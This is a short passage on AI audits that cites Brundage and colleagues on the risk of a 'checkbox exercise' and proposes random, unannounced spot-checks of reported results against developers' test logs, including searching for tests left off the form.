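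Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". An auditor could reduce that risk by choosing a few results at random, without warning, and comparing each entry with the developer's test logs. The auditor should also search the logs for tests the developer ran but left off the form, since checking only the published entries would never uncover them.
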